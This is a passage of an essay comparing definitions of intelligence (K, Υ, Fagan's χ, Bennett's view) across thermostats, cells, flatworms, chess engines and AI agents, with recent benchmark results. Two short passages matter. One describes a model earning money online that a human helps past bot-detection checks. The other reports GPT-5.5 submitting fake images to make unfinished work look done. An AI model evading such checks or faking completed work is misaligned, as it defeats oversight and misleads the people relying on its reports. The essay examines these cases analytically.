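The least familiar condition, the one about aspects, is that a thought presents its object in one way and leaves out others. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but a person who doesn't know this can hope to see one and not the other. An amoeba crawls towards cyclic AMP whether the chemical comes from another cell or from a pipette, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it represents "cyclic AMP", "another cell" or neither.

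Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that tissues have all three features in a basic form. They cite the stored two-headed pattern in flatworms and the voltage patterns that mark where organs will form. The voltage patterns are sparse and don't specify the forces that shape an organ, so they work only because the cells interpret them in a shared way, as speakers do with words. As examples of error, they cite the tissues that misread signals and ant colonies that fall for visual illusions.

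Adams asks for a system that represents a thing under one aspect rather than another, but the comparison with words shows only that the code is arbitrary. An engineer can wire a thermostat so that either a high or a low voltage stands for a cold room, and neither choice makes the thermostat represent the cold under a particular aspect. Better evidence would be a tissue that responded differently to two signals of the same thing, then began to treat them alike after learning that they always occur together.

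Adams's objection weakens claims about cognition more than it weakens definitions of intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that a high search efficiency, *K*, does not by itself amount to cognition in Adams's demanding sense. Coelho Mollo leaves open whether every intelligent system is cognitive. He notes that philosophers often add to Adams's kind of view the condition that a representation's meaning must not depend on somebody else's purposes. A chess program's symbols might fail this condition because they stand for bishops only because its programmers decided they would. Under a definition based on behaviour, a program could fail the condition and still be intelligent.

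### Figdor on functions and their histories

The philosopher Carrie Figdor criticises what she calls the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". As Chis-Ciure and Levin describe her argument, biologists identify a trait by its evolutionary history and by the structure that carries it out, and a cognitive function evolves together with that structure. On this view, abstracting a function from one species and attributing it to a distantly related one ignores both the history and the structure.

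Biologists count a bat's wing and a fly's wing as different traits, even though both produce flight, because only the bat's is a modified forelimb. "Memory" in a flatworm's trunk and "memory" in a mouse's brain might likewise be different traits that share a name.

Chis-Ciure and Levin give two answers. First, Levin sees such claims as engineering hypotheses, to be judged by whether they lead to discoveries. Second, their definition of a problem space takes material into account. An amoeba's constraints and horizon come from the physics of the cell, and the energy its moves use can be measured in joules or in ATP (the molecule cells use to store energy). A system made of something else would have different constraints and energy use, so its *K* might also differ.

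This approach accounts for a system's structure better than its history. Two systems with the same constraints and costs get the same *K*, even if one evolved over a billion years and the other was manufactured last week. The published scores also leave out the energy that the material uses, because they measure only time in seconds.

Figdor's principle is useful to a biologist who wants to know whether a worm and a mouse inherited the same capacity, but less useful for measuring how well each solves a problem. An engineer can compare the lift of a bat's wing, a fly's wing and an aeroplane's without considering ancestry. A definition that covers machines can't require shared descent, because machines have none.

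### Block's lookup table

The thermostat's policy is a table with three rows, one for each kind of temperature reading. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for a person by using a much larger table, which lists a sensible response to every possible input. The machine looks up each input and gives the listed response. Block argued that such a machine is obviously not intelligent, though nobody could tell its behaviour from a human's. He concluded that definitions of intelligence based on behaviour must be wrong.

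The table would need 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, rows to cover every possible 100-character opening message written with an alphabet of 30 symbols. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Each further message in the conversation would multiply the number of rows again.

Coelho Mollo replies that Block's machine is conceivable but contrary to the laws of nature, as Block mostly recognises, and that intuitions about such outlandish cases may not deserve much weight. His working characterisation is meant for scientists studying real systems. It can be expected to fail in contrived cases, but that doesn't make it less useful elsewhere. He responds similarly to cases where it would miss intelligence that is there. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be intelligent but unable to show it, so an observer has to look beyond the person's actual behaviour and ask whether the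 person belongs to a kind that typically behaves intelligently, or still has abilities that the body can't express.

Legg and Hutter can't use this reply so easily, because they chose a strict definition over a workable test and meant it to cover every possible agent. Their score, Υ, depends only on what an agent does, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1, so rewards that arrive very late add almost nothing to the score. If an agent can receive only a limited number of different signals, then a finite table that copies AIXI's moves for long enough, and does anything at all afterwards, comes as close to the maximum score as one likes. Nobody could work out the table's entries, but it exists mathematically, and its Υ score is higher than any person's.

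A defender of Υ could accept this. The score measures what an agent will achieve, and anyone negotiating against the table would have every reason to treat it as a brilliant opponent. "Intelligence" would then mean something closer to effectiveness than to thinking.

*K* is open to the same objection. In the passage behind the fence, a toy dog with a table that reads "step forwards" nine times reaches the bone in nine steps and gets the same *K* of 0.95 as a real dog that finds its way by sight. Chollet's measure and Corcoran and colleagues' account of cognition are less open to it, because both distinguish looking up a stored answer from working it out.

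Small lookup tables are possible. Chess programs use tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, and play those positions without a mistake. The laws of nature therefore rule out lookup tables only for definitions that demand success across a very wide range of situations. A program that has stored the answers can pass a narrow test.

### The program and the machine that runs it

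Bennett attacks the idea that software has a level of intelligence at all. He describes success as the outcome of three things in turn. A program *f*₁ runs on hardware *f*₂, which turns it into behaviour, and an environment *f*₃ turns the behaviour into success or failure:

success = *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁))

The same program can produce different outcomes on different hardware or in a different environment. Bennett concludes that claims about success based on the program alone are "pointless."

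If an electrician rewires a thermostat so that its heating signal cools the room, its program stays the same but no longer keeps the room comfortable. Without any wiring, the question of how well the program regulates temperature has no answer. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 similarly depended on the harness that presented the game to the model.

Bennett calls the habit of treating AI as a mind made of software *computational dualism*. Descartes thought the pineal gland connected an immaterial mind to the body, and in Bennett's view AI researchers have put a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the gland's place. His main example is that Υ depends on its reference machine.

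His alternative scores the whole system. If system A can complete every task that B can, and more, A is more adaptable. He argues that to generalise well, a system should adopt the rule that constrains its behaviour least while still meeting its requirements, rather than the rule with the shortest description. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this choice improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the rule with the shortest description.

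The ordering leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If A can swim but not climb, and B can climb but not swim, neither can do all of the other's tasks. Choosing how much each task counts would settle the order, but Legg and Hutter already attempted that with their weights.

Bennett's argument also doesn't favour any particular material. Two pieces of hardware that turn a program into the same behaviour at the same speed and cost are interchangeable in his formula. The argument does rule out ranking a program before specifying what it will run on and be connected to. Engineers can meet this requirement by naming the whole system they tested.

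### Physical limits on an intelligent system

Computation also uses energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

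Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, builds a definition on this principle and extends it from heat to other quantities that physics conserves, such as angular momentum. Fagan defines intelligence as

χ = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

The information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If two robots do the same useful work but one irreversibly processes half as much information as the other, its χ is twice as high.

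Fagan finds the work by comparing what happens in the surroundings with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. For example, a hiker gets credit for a landslide only if they started it, perhaps by moving a stone, and the landslide was their goal. Fagan also uses physics to help decide where the agent ends, by looking for the smallest boundary that gives the highest efficiency.

Fagan calls the framework "substrate-neutral", and the definition is neutral in that the same formula applies to brains and graphics processors. But scores can still differ greatly between materials. Landauer's minimum is the same for neurons and silicon at the same temperature, so any difference between them has to come from how each is built, including how much information it discards on the way to its goal.

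Measuring achievement as work produces strange comparisons. An operator who deliberately opens a sluice gate by pressing a button may release 10¹² joules of energy from falling water, while a mathematician who spends a year on a proof does only the small amount of physical work needed to write it down. The operator's χ would be vastly higher, although pressing the button takes almost no intelligence. As with *K*, it is safer to compare systems that have the same goal.

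### Grounding without a body

Material would also matter if intelligence needed a living body. Supporters of *embodied cognition* argue that symbols get their meaning from physical interaction with the world. Ma and Narayanan think intelligence requires *grounding* but not a body. Grounding means that symbols have stable meanings tied to something outside the symbols. A body provides grounding, and a digital environment with consistent rules can too.

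On one view, intelligence consists of four abilities, none of which requires a body: motivation, prediction, understanding causes, and learning from experience. Motivation requires some states to count as better than others, and this value has to come from outside the symbols. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone. Understanding causes requires interaction, because an agent has to act and see what changes. Learning from experience requires a source of value and a way to improve, and programs have had both in chess and Go.

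Biologists may object that an organism's motivation comes from having to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing world, and that a digital task could be as demanding. Their answer fits definitions that score a system's success at whatever goal it has. It won't satisfy Jaeger, or Weinbaum and Veitas, who want to know how anything comes to matter to the system at all.

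Ma and Narayanan illustrate their position with a language model that has to earn money online. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, sells small pieces of software and compares which line of work pays best. A cooperative human follows its instructions, moves the money and gets the model past checks designed to keep out bots. The example shows that much intelligent work doesn't involve a body, but the system that earns the money still includes one, because the human does the steps the model can't. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a clearer example of problem-solving without a body, because a model can finish them by acting on coloured grids alone.

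Ma and Narayanan respond to the objection that computers are themselves physical objects by arguing that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations. The physical form of a working computer doesn't change which answer it reaches, but it does affect how long the computer takes and how much energy it uses, and Bennett and Fagan count both. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise in embodied systems first, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and their own conclusion depends largely on their definition, which leaves out physical intuition.

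### Learning in single cells

Experiments can partly answer whether neurons are necessary, and most of these experiments study learning. The simplest kind of learning is *habituation*, in which a response fades as a harmless stimulus repeats. *Associative learning* is more demanding. For example, Pavlov's dog heard a bell before getting food, and came to salivate at the bell alone.

Habituation in single cells is well established. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, contracts when jolted but stops responding after repeated jolts. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) reports that it does this with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. If both inherited that machinery from a common ancestor, the case is weaker evidence for multiple realisability than it looks, because the mechanism is partly the same. However, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor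 coeruleus* (2026) reports that two drugs that block protein production have the opposite effect on *Stentor* to the one they have on animals.

Reviewers disagree about associative learning. Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021), in *Where Association Ends*, found growing evidence of it in many groups of invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in single-celled organisms after more than a century of experiments, and none in plants. *Learning in a simple biological system* describes, for example, early studies that seemed to show that the single-celled *Tetrahymena* could learn to avoid light, and another study that failed to replicate them.

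Poor controls are a further problem. In one experiment, researchers paired a vibration with an electric shock until *Paramecium caudatum* avoided the vibration even without the shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that they hadn't ruled out simpler explanations. Shocks might make a cell more responsive to everything, including vibrations. To exclude this, experimenters need a second group that receives just as many shocks and vibrations, but never together.

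Another way to rule out general jumpiness is to show that cells respond to one signal but not to a similar one. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium*, that seemed to distinguish tones of 300 and 500 hertz after training with shocks. They remembered for at least 24 hours and lost the response when the tone kept coming without a shock. Other experiments on ciliates with shock or heat found no association. The article still calls the evidence "highly suggestive", which is a generous description of such mixed results.

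Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, take the opposite view to Loy and colleagues. Beatrice Gelber had reported Pavlovian conditioning in *Paramecium aurelia*, and they argue that the criticisms that led biologists to dismiss her can now be reinterpreted. They also think she disappeared from the historical record partly because of the prevailing belief that single cells couldn't learn. That belief may explain why few people followed up her results, but only new experiments can show that she was right.

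Some of the better recent evidence comes from amoebae. In an electric field they normally crawl towards the cathode. The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes how researchers switched on the field and put an attractive peptide at the opposite electrode, the anode. The cells began to move towards the anode, and conditioned cells still did so in a field with no peptide. *Cell Motility and Cancer* reports that the researchers tracked more than 700 cells under different conditions, and that the cells later lost the new behaviour. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) compared several species. These results are harder to explain without learning than the paramecium's, because a cell that had merely become more responsive should have headed for the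 cathode more readily instead of reversing direction.

*Stentor* may also be able to form associations. Refractor, a science news site, describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers delivered a weak tap before a strong one. Gershman said the result surprised him because there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in *Stentor*, and the evidence from other single cells was controversial.

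Loy and colleagues' conclusion covered paramecia and the slime mould *Physarum*, so the findings in amoebae and *Stentor* don't directly contradict it, but they make it unlikely that associative learning requires a nervous system. Whether such learning is common among single cells is still uncertain, and one learned association falls far short of the generality that Coelho Mollo requires of an intelligent system.

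### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

Theory gives a reason to expect learning without neurons. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including that of a neural network. A very small circuit is enough for conditioning. Suppose a cell makes a long-lasting protein M only while two chemicals, "bell" and "food", are both present. The cell responds whenever food is present, or when the bell chemical and M are present together. At first the bell chemical alone does nothing. After the two chemicals have appeared together, M remains in the cell, and the bell chemical alone triggers the response. The cell stores the memory as the amount of M, without changing any gene or connection.

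In a 2025 study described by Chis-Ciure and Levin, Pigozzi and colleagues looked for such behaviour in simulated *gene regulatory networks*, in which genes switch one another on and off. One node stands for the bell, another for the food, and a third, the response node, for salivation. At first, activating the bell node alone has no effect on the response node. After the experimenter activates the bell and food nodes together, the bell node alone produces a strong response. Simulated networks of this kind also show habituation and its opposite, sensitisation, in which a response grows with repetition. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* reports that further stimuli can erase such memories without any rewiring.

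A simulation like this can prove that a network obeying the model's equations would show conditioning. If the equations describe a real cell well enough, the cell needs neither neurons nor new connections to form an association. This helps the case that many materials can support learning, because it gives experimenters particular networks to look for instead of a general argument about chemistry.

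But the model can't prove that any cell learns this way. In a living cell, random variation in the number of molecules might wipe out the memory, the reactions might run at different speeds from those in the model, or the response might be too weak to change what the cell does. A network with ten nodes also offers 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign the three roles, so a researcher who tries them all may find one that works by luck. Comparing real networks with randomly wired ones of the same size would show whether conditioning is more common than expected by chance.

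A simulation also cannot settle whether a network that passes Pavlov's test has learned in Adams's sense. He and Levin could look at the same output and disagree about whether the network represents anything. The biological question is easier to settle. Experimenters could take two drugs that act on the chosen genes, give them to one group of living cells together and to another group at separate times, and then measure how each group responds to the first drug alone.

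## The same systems judged by each definition

One can describe a thermostat, a cell or a computer program either as a searcher in a problem space or as an agent that earns rewards. Most terms in one description have counterparts in the other, but *K* and Υ can still rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Translating a problem space into an agent's task

The five parts that Chis-Ciure and Levin put into a problem space each have a counterpart in the agent–environment loop.

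| Problem space | Agent and environment | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| States | States of the environment | The agent may observe only part of the state |
| Operators | Actions | The cost of a move has to go into the reward |
| Constraints | Actions that are unavailable or do nothing | Very little |
| Evaluation | Reward | The score comes from outside the system |
| Horizon | How far the policy looks ahead | Look-ahead belongs to the agent, not the problem |

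The evaluation is the hardest part to translate. For the dog behind the fence, it was the straight-line distance to the bone. If a researcher turned this distance into a reward, giving the dog more at each step the closer it was to the bone, the dog would get more per step for standing at the fence, one metre away, than anywhere on the detour before the last metre. The translation works better if the dog gets a reward only for reaching the bone, and the distance is its own guess about where the reward is.

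The reward can also fail to reflect how many steps the dog takes. If the bone is worth 1 whenever the dog arrives, a dog that walks straight there in nine steps earns as much as one that wanders for 81. The researcher can fix this by making the reward shrink by, say, 1% with each step. The direct dog then earns 0.91 and the wandering dog 0.52 on average. *K* depends only on the ratio of 81 to 9, so calculating it doesn't require choosing such a rate.

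Changing the horizon hardly affects the numbers, because a blind searcher doesn't look ahead, but it does affect what counts as the same problem. On Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition, a dog that looks one step ahead and a dog that looks nine steps ahead are strictly in different problem spaces, even in the same passage. An AI researcher would call them different agents in the same environment.

A bigger difference is that *K* applies to one space, which the observer already knows, while Υ is an average over environments that the agent has to learn about. Suppose there are ten boxes, and someone puts food in the same box every day for 20 days. A dog that opens boxes at random and forgets which it has tried needs ten tries a day on average. One trained dog only ever opens box 3. Another dog tries the boxes in random order on the first day, which takes 5.5 tries on average, and afterwards goes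 straight to the right one.

If the food is in box 3, the trained dog needs one try a day and has a *K* of 1. The learner averages 1.2 tries and has a *K* of 0.91. But suppose the food is equally likely to be in any box, and a dog earns 1 on each day its first try succeeds. Over the 20 days, the trained dog earns an average of 2 and the learner an average of 19.1.

An experimenter could also calculate *K* over all ten possible locations. The trained dog would then get the worst possible score, because it never finds the food in nine of them. So *K* can reflect learning only if the experimenter makes the uncertainty part of the problem. Υ always includes this uncertainty, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in.

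### A specialist and a generalist

Differences in breadth can reverse a ranking. The table shows each system's average cost of solving each of three problems, with *K* in brackets, and how many of the problems the system solves at an average cost of 50 or less.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total *K* | Solved for at most 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 1,000,000 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 0 | 0 |
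| Specialist | 10 (5) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 5 | 1 |
| Generalist | 100,000 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 3 | 2 |

The specialist has the higher total *K*, 5 to 3, but the generalist solves two problems to the specialist's one. Counting solved problems with equal weights is a simple stand-in for Υ, in which success in any one environment earns at most 1. *K* has no such limit, so one very high score can outweigh all the other results.

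Strictly, *K* values for separate tasks can't be added, but adding up the costs instead doesn't help the generalist. The total cost for all three problems is 1,000,200 for blind search, 210 for the specialist and 100,020 for the generalist, so the specialist's *K* is 3.7 and the generalist's is 1.0.

The generalist's win depends on the limit of 50. At a limit of 100, the specialist wins 3 to 2, because blind search is good enough for the two easy problems. The specialist also wins at a limit of 50 if the first problem counts for more than the other two together. So neither way of scoring shows which system is more intelligent until someone decides how much each problem matters and how good a solution has to be.

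The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results for AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall lead is small and could easily disappear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the Epoch newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October.

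### Verdicts on five systems

The next table applies four standards to five systems. The standards are *K*, Υ, Corcoran and colleagues' requirement that a system compare the likely results of its actions, and Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects. Nobody can calculate Υ, so its entries are estimates. The AI agent is Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in November 2026, together with the software that lets it use tools.

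| System | *K* on one problem | Υ | Compares results | Adapts to new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About 1.5, heating a cold room | Very low | No | No |
| Amoeba | About 2.2, following a gradient | Very low | Not shown | Untested |
| Regenerating flatworm | About 0 to above 40, in barium | Low | Not shown for its tissues | Untested for its tissues |
| Chess engine | About 8 or 14, in a forced win | Low | Yes, in chess | Only if given the new rules |
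| AI agent | Over 1,900, writing a short program | Highest of the five | Apparently yes | Yes, in many tasks |

To score the thermostat, suppose the heater warms a room by half a degree a minute, the room cools at the same rate when the heater is off, and it never gets colder than 10 °C. Starting from 15 °C, the thermostat reaches 20 °C in 10 minutes. Someone who switched the heater on or off at random each minute would take about 300 minutes. This gives the thermostat a *K* of about 1.5, not far below the amoeba's, even though it compares nothing and can't cope with a rewired heater. This verdict assumes that doing better than chance is enough for some intelligence. Someone who also requires varied means, as James did, would give the thermostat little or no credit.

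The disagreement about the amoeba depends on how the cell is connected to the test. Legg and Hutter's environments send symbols, which a cell can't read. An experimenter could turn each observation into a pulse of cyclic AMP from one side or the other, and treat the direction the cell crawls as its action. Choosing a reward is harder, because there may be no chemical that teaches an amoeba what to do in an arbitrary task. A very low score could mean that the cell can't learn or that the experimenter chose the wrong signals. *K* avoids this difficulty because the experimenter studies the cell in a problem it already faces.

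Υ does not easily capture the flatworm's most impressive ability, regrowing a head destroyed by barium, because nothing in Legg and Hutter's loop can damage the agent. One could treat the worm's tissue as the agent, changes in gene activity as its actions and a working head as the reward, but this would be only one environment among infinitely many. Rating the worm low on Υ therefore means treating recovery from damage as no more important than any other single task.

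Chess fits Newell and Simon's view of intelligence as a way to avert an explosion of search. Suppose a player can force a win in ten moves, but at each turn only one of 30 legal moves keeps the win, and the game returns to the starting position after every mistake. A player who moves at random will need about 6 × 10¹⁴ moves on average to win. An engine needs ten, so its *K* is about 14 if only moves count as search. If the engine examines a million positions before each move and those count too, its *K* is about 8.

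The engine has a low Υ for the same reasons as Deep Blue. It gets mixed results on the other two standards. An engine that looks ahead compares the results of thousands of moves, so it does what Corcoran and colleagues' imaginary third bacterium does, at least within chess. But if someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the engine would keep trying to deliver checkmate until a programmer updated it, because it can't notice that the consequences of its moves have changed.

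The AI agent's *K* is very high because it is measured against blind search, which almost never produces a working program. With a keyboard of 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters. Even if 10²⁴ of them were working versions of the program, a random typist would need about 10¹⁹⁷⁶ attempts to produce one. An agent that gets it right on the first attempt has a *K* of 1,976, and so does a student who does the same. Because the size of this number depends on assuming that the alternative to skill is random typing, it can't be used to compare the agent with an amoeba.

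### How broad a current AI agent is

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to the agent's breadth. It consists of real freelance projects, and the score is the share on which human judges decide that a paying client would accept the agent's work. The index has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

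When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% means the agent still fails most of the projects. But the index compares it with a specialist in each field, and few architects could also produce acceptable animation and audio. If breadth matters as much as it does in Υ, the agent may already do better than any one person on this set of tasks, though a specialist is the better choice for a client who needs one job done reliably.

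The verdict also depends on the standard used. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both results can be true, because work can meet most of its requirements and still not be good enough to use.

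Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a similarly mixed verdict. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. He considers its abilities still jagged, with some well below people's, though the gaps no longer consist of simple errors. Such gaps don't show in an average, which is a reason to look at results by task as well as in total.

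### Organisms and AI compared

Pezzulo and Levin argue that the flexibility and scalability of living things are "largely unparalleled in current AI systems". Three of their reasons are easy to check against recent systems: organisms cope with situations they have never met, set themselves new goals, and keep rebuilding their own parts.

The claim about new situations is out of date for tasks on a computer. In mid-2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 easily led on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, and AI systems have since completed them. Mantell and Stewart describe similar progress on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, where in six months the best general models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Unlike a chess engine, these models also write software and answer questions about law.

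Such tests mostly vary the task and leave the agent intact, whereas the tadpoles with eyes on their tails had to cope with changes to their own bodies. Experimenters could test an AI agent in a similar way by swapping the effects of two of its commands halfway through a task, or by disabling the tool it uses most. Pezzulo and Levin recommend borrowing this kind of disturbance from biology, along with the analysis of how systems fail. An agent that recovered from many unannounced changes would show the kind of flexibility they admire in tadpoles.

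The contrast on new goals is more accurate, but still less sharp than it sounds. Pezzulo and Levin point out that developers usually supply an AI system's training data, possible actions and rewards. Users also supply its tasks. Within a task, however, agents choose many goals of their own. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, he supplied the general goal and the model chose the particular one, a video with a twist ending. People are somewhat similar in that they don't choose to get hungry, but a hungry person looks for food without being asked.

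Pezzulo and Levin also say that organisms can generate new goals when old ones become unreachable, but this is hard to tell apart from failure. 新智元 describes a 3D-modelling project in which GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. The agent may have adopted a new goal of making the work look finished, or it may simply have failed and hidden the failure. An experimenter could test this by exposing the fake. If the agent kept finding new ways to make the work look finished when honest work was possible, that would be evidence of a different goal.

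Living tissue and AI models differ most clearly in their ability to rebuild themselves. When surgeons graft a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb, which suits its new position better. The cells at its tip become fingers even though nothing has damaged them. People make and replace the chips that run an AI model, and the model's learned connection strengths usually stay fixed while it is in use.

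AI systems rebuild software, which could include the programs around them. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI was used to translate the 500,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks. They also think AI is probably already helping to produce better training data for the next generation of models. Helping to train a new model is closer to having offspring than to healing, because the model that does the work stays the same.

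Rebuilding one's own parts probably doesn't belong in a definition of intelligence, though. Salamanders can regrow a leg and people can't, but nobody concludes from this that salamanders are more intelligent. Pezzulo and Levin treat autonomy, which includes self-maintenance, as a third axis beside flexibility and scalability. They consider it a precondition for everything else in organisms but not necessarily in machines. They also concede that the way developers train AI is "rapidly changing", as methods such as self-play and curiosity let systems find more of their own problems.

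### Which definition suits which purpose

Chen describes how Carnap handled a similar dispute about probability. Carnap noticed that scholars criticising one another's definitions were often defining different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, as when a detective calls a suspect's guilt probable. Others meant how often something happens in the long run, as when a casino calculates odds. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both. Chen nevertheless wants a single definition of intelligence, so that "more intelligent" means the same for two programs as for two people. But the reversed rankings suggest that *K* and Υ measure different things, and which to use depends on the purpose.

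*K* is useful for comparing unlike organisms if they can face the same task. Suppose a mouse finds the food in a maze in 20 seconds, and a mouse that wanders at random takes 200. An ant takes 300 seconds, and an ant that wanders at random takes 30,000. The mouse is faster, but its *K* is 1 and the ant's is 2. Comparing each animal with a random wanderer that has the same body separates skill at navigating from speed of movement. Biologists could measure both baselines by removing the smells and landmarks that the animals use.

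Many organisms have no task in common, so comparing them by a single number loses more information than it provides. Solé and colleagues compare systems on several dimensions, and Pezzulo and Levin suggest placing each system on their three axes. A flatworm could then rank above a chess engine in autonomy and below it in flexible play, and no one would have to decide which is more intelligent overall. Pezzulo and Levin also speculate that very different systems arrive at similar solutions when they face similar problems, as eyes evolved several times in separate lineages. If so, biologists and engineers may find more shared tasks than they expect.

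The agent-based approach is better for ranking general-purpose systems because it includes breadth and learning, and success at one task can't outweigh everything else. Anyone who uses it in practice still has to choose the tasks and their weights. A software company should probably pay more attention to Epoch's software score than to its overall index, while a university might give mathematics more weight.

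Problem spaces are more useful for finding goal-directed parts within a larger system, because a researcher can start with a state that the system returns to and then look for the part responsible. This could work for AI agents as well as for tissues. In the Remote Labor Index tests of July 2026, one program did the work, and a second, acting as a demanding client, checked it against the instructions and sent it back for changes. Suppose an experimenter told the first program that the client wanted a red logo and told the second that the client wanted a blue one. If the logo turned out blue, and returned to blue when someone recoloured it red partway through the work, the goal that steered the work would be in the checking program. The agent's overall score couldn't show this, because it measures the two programs together.
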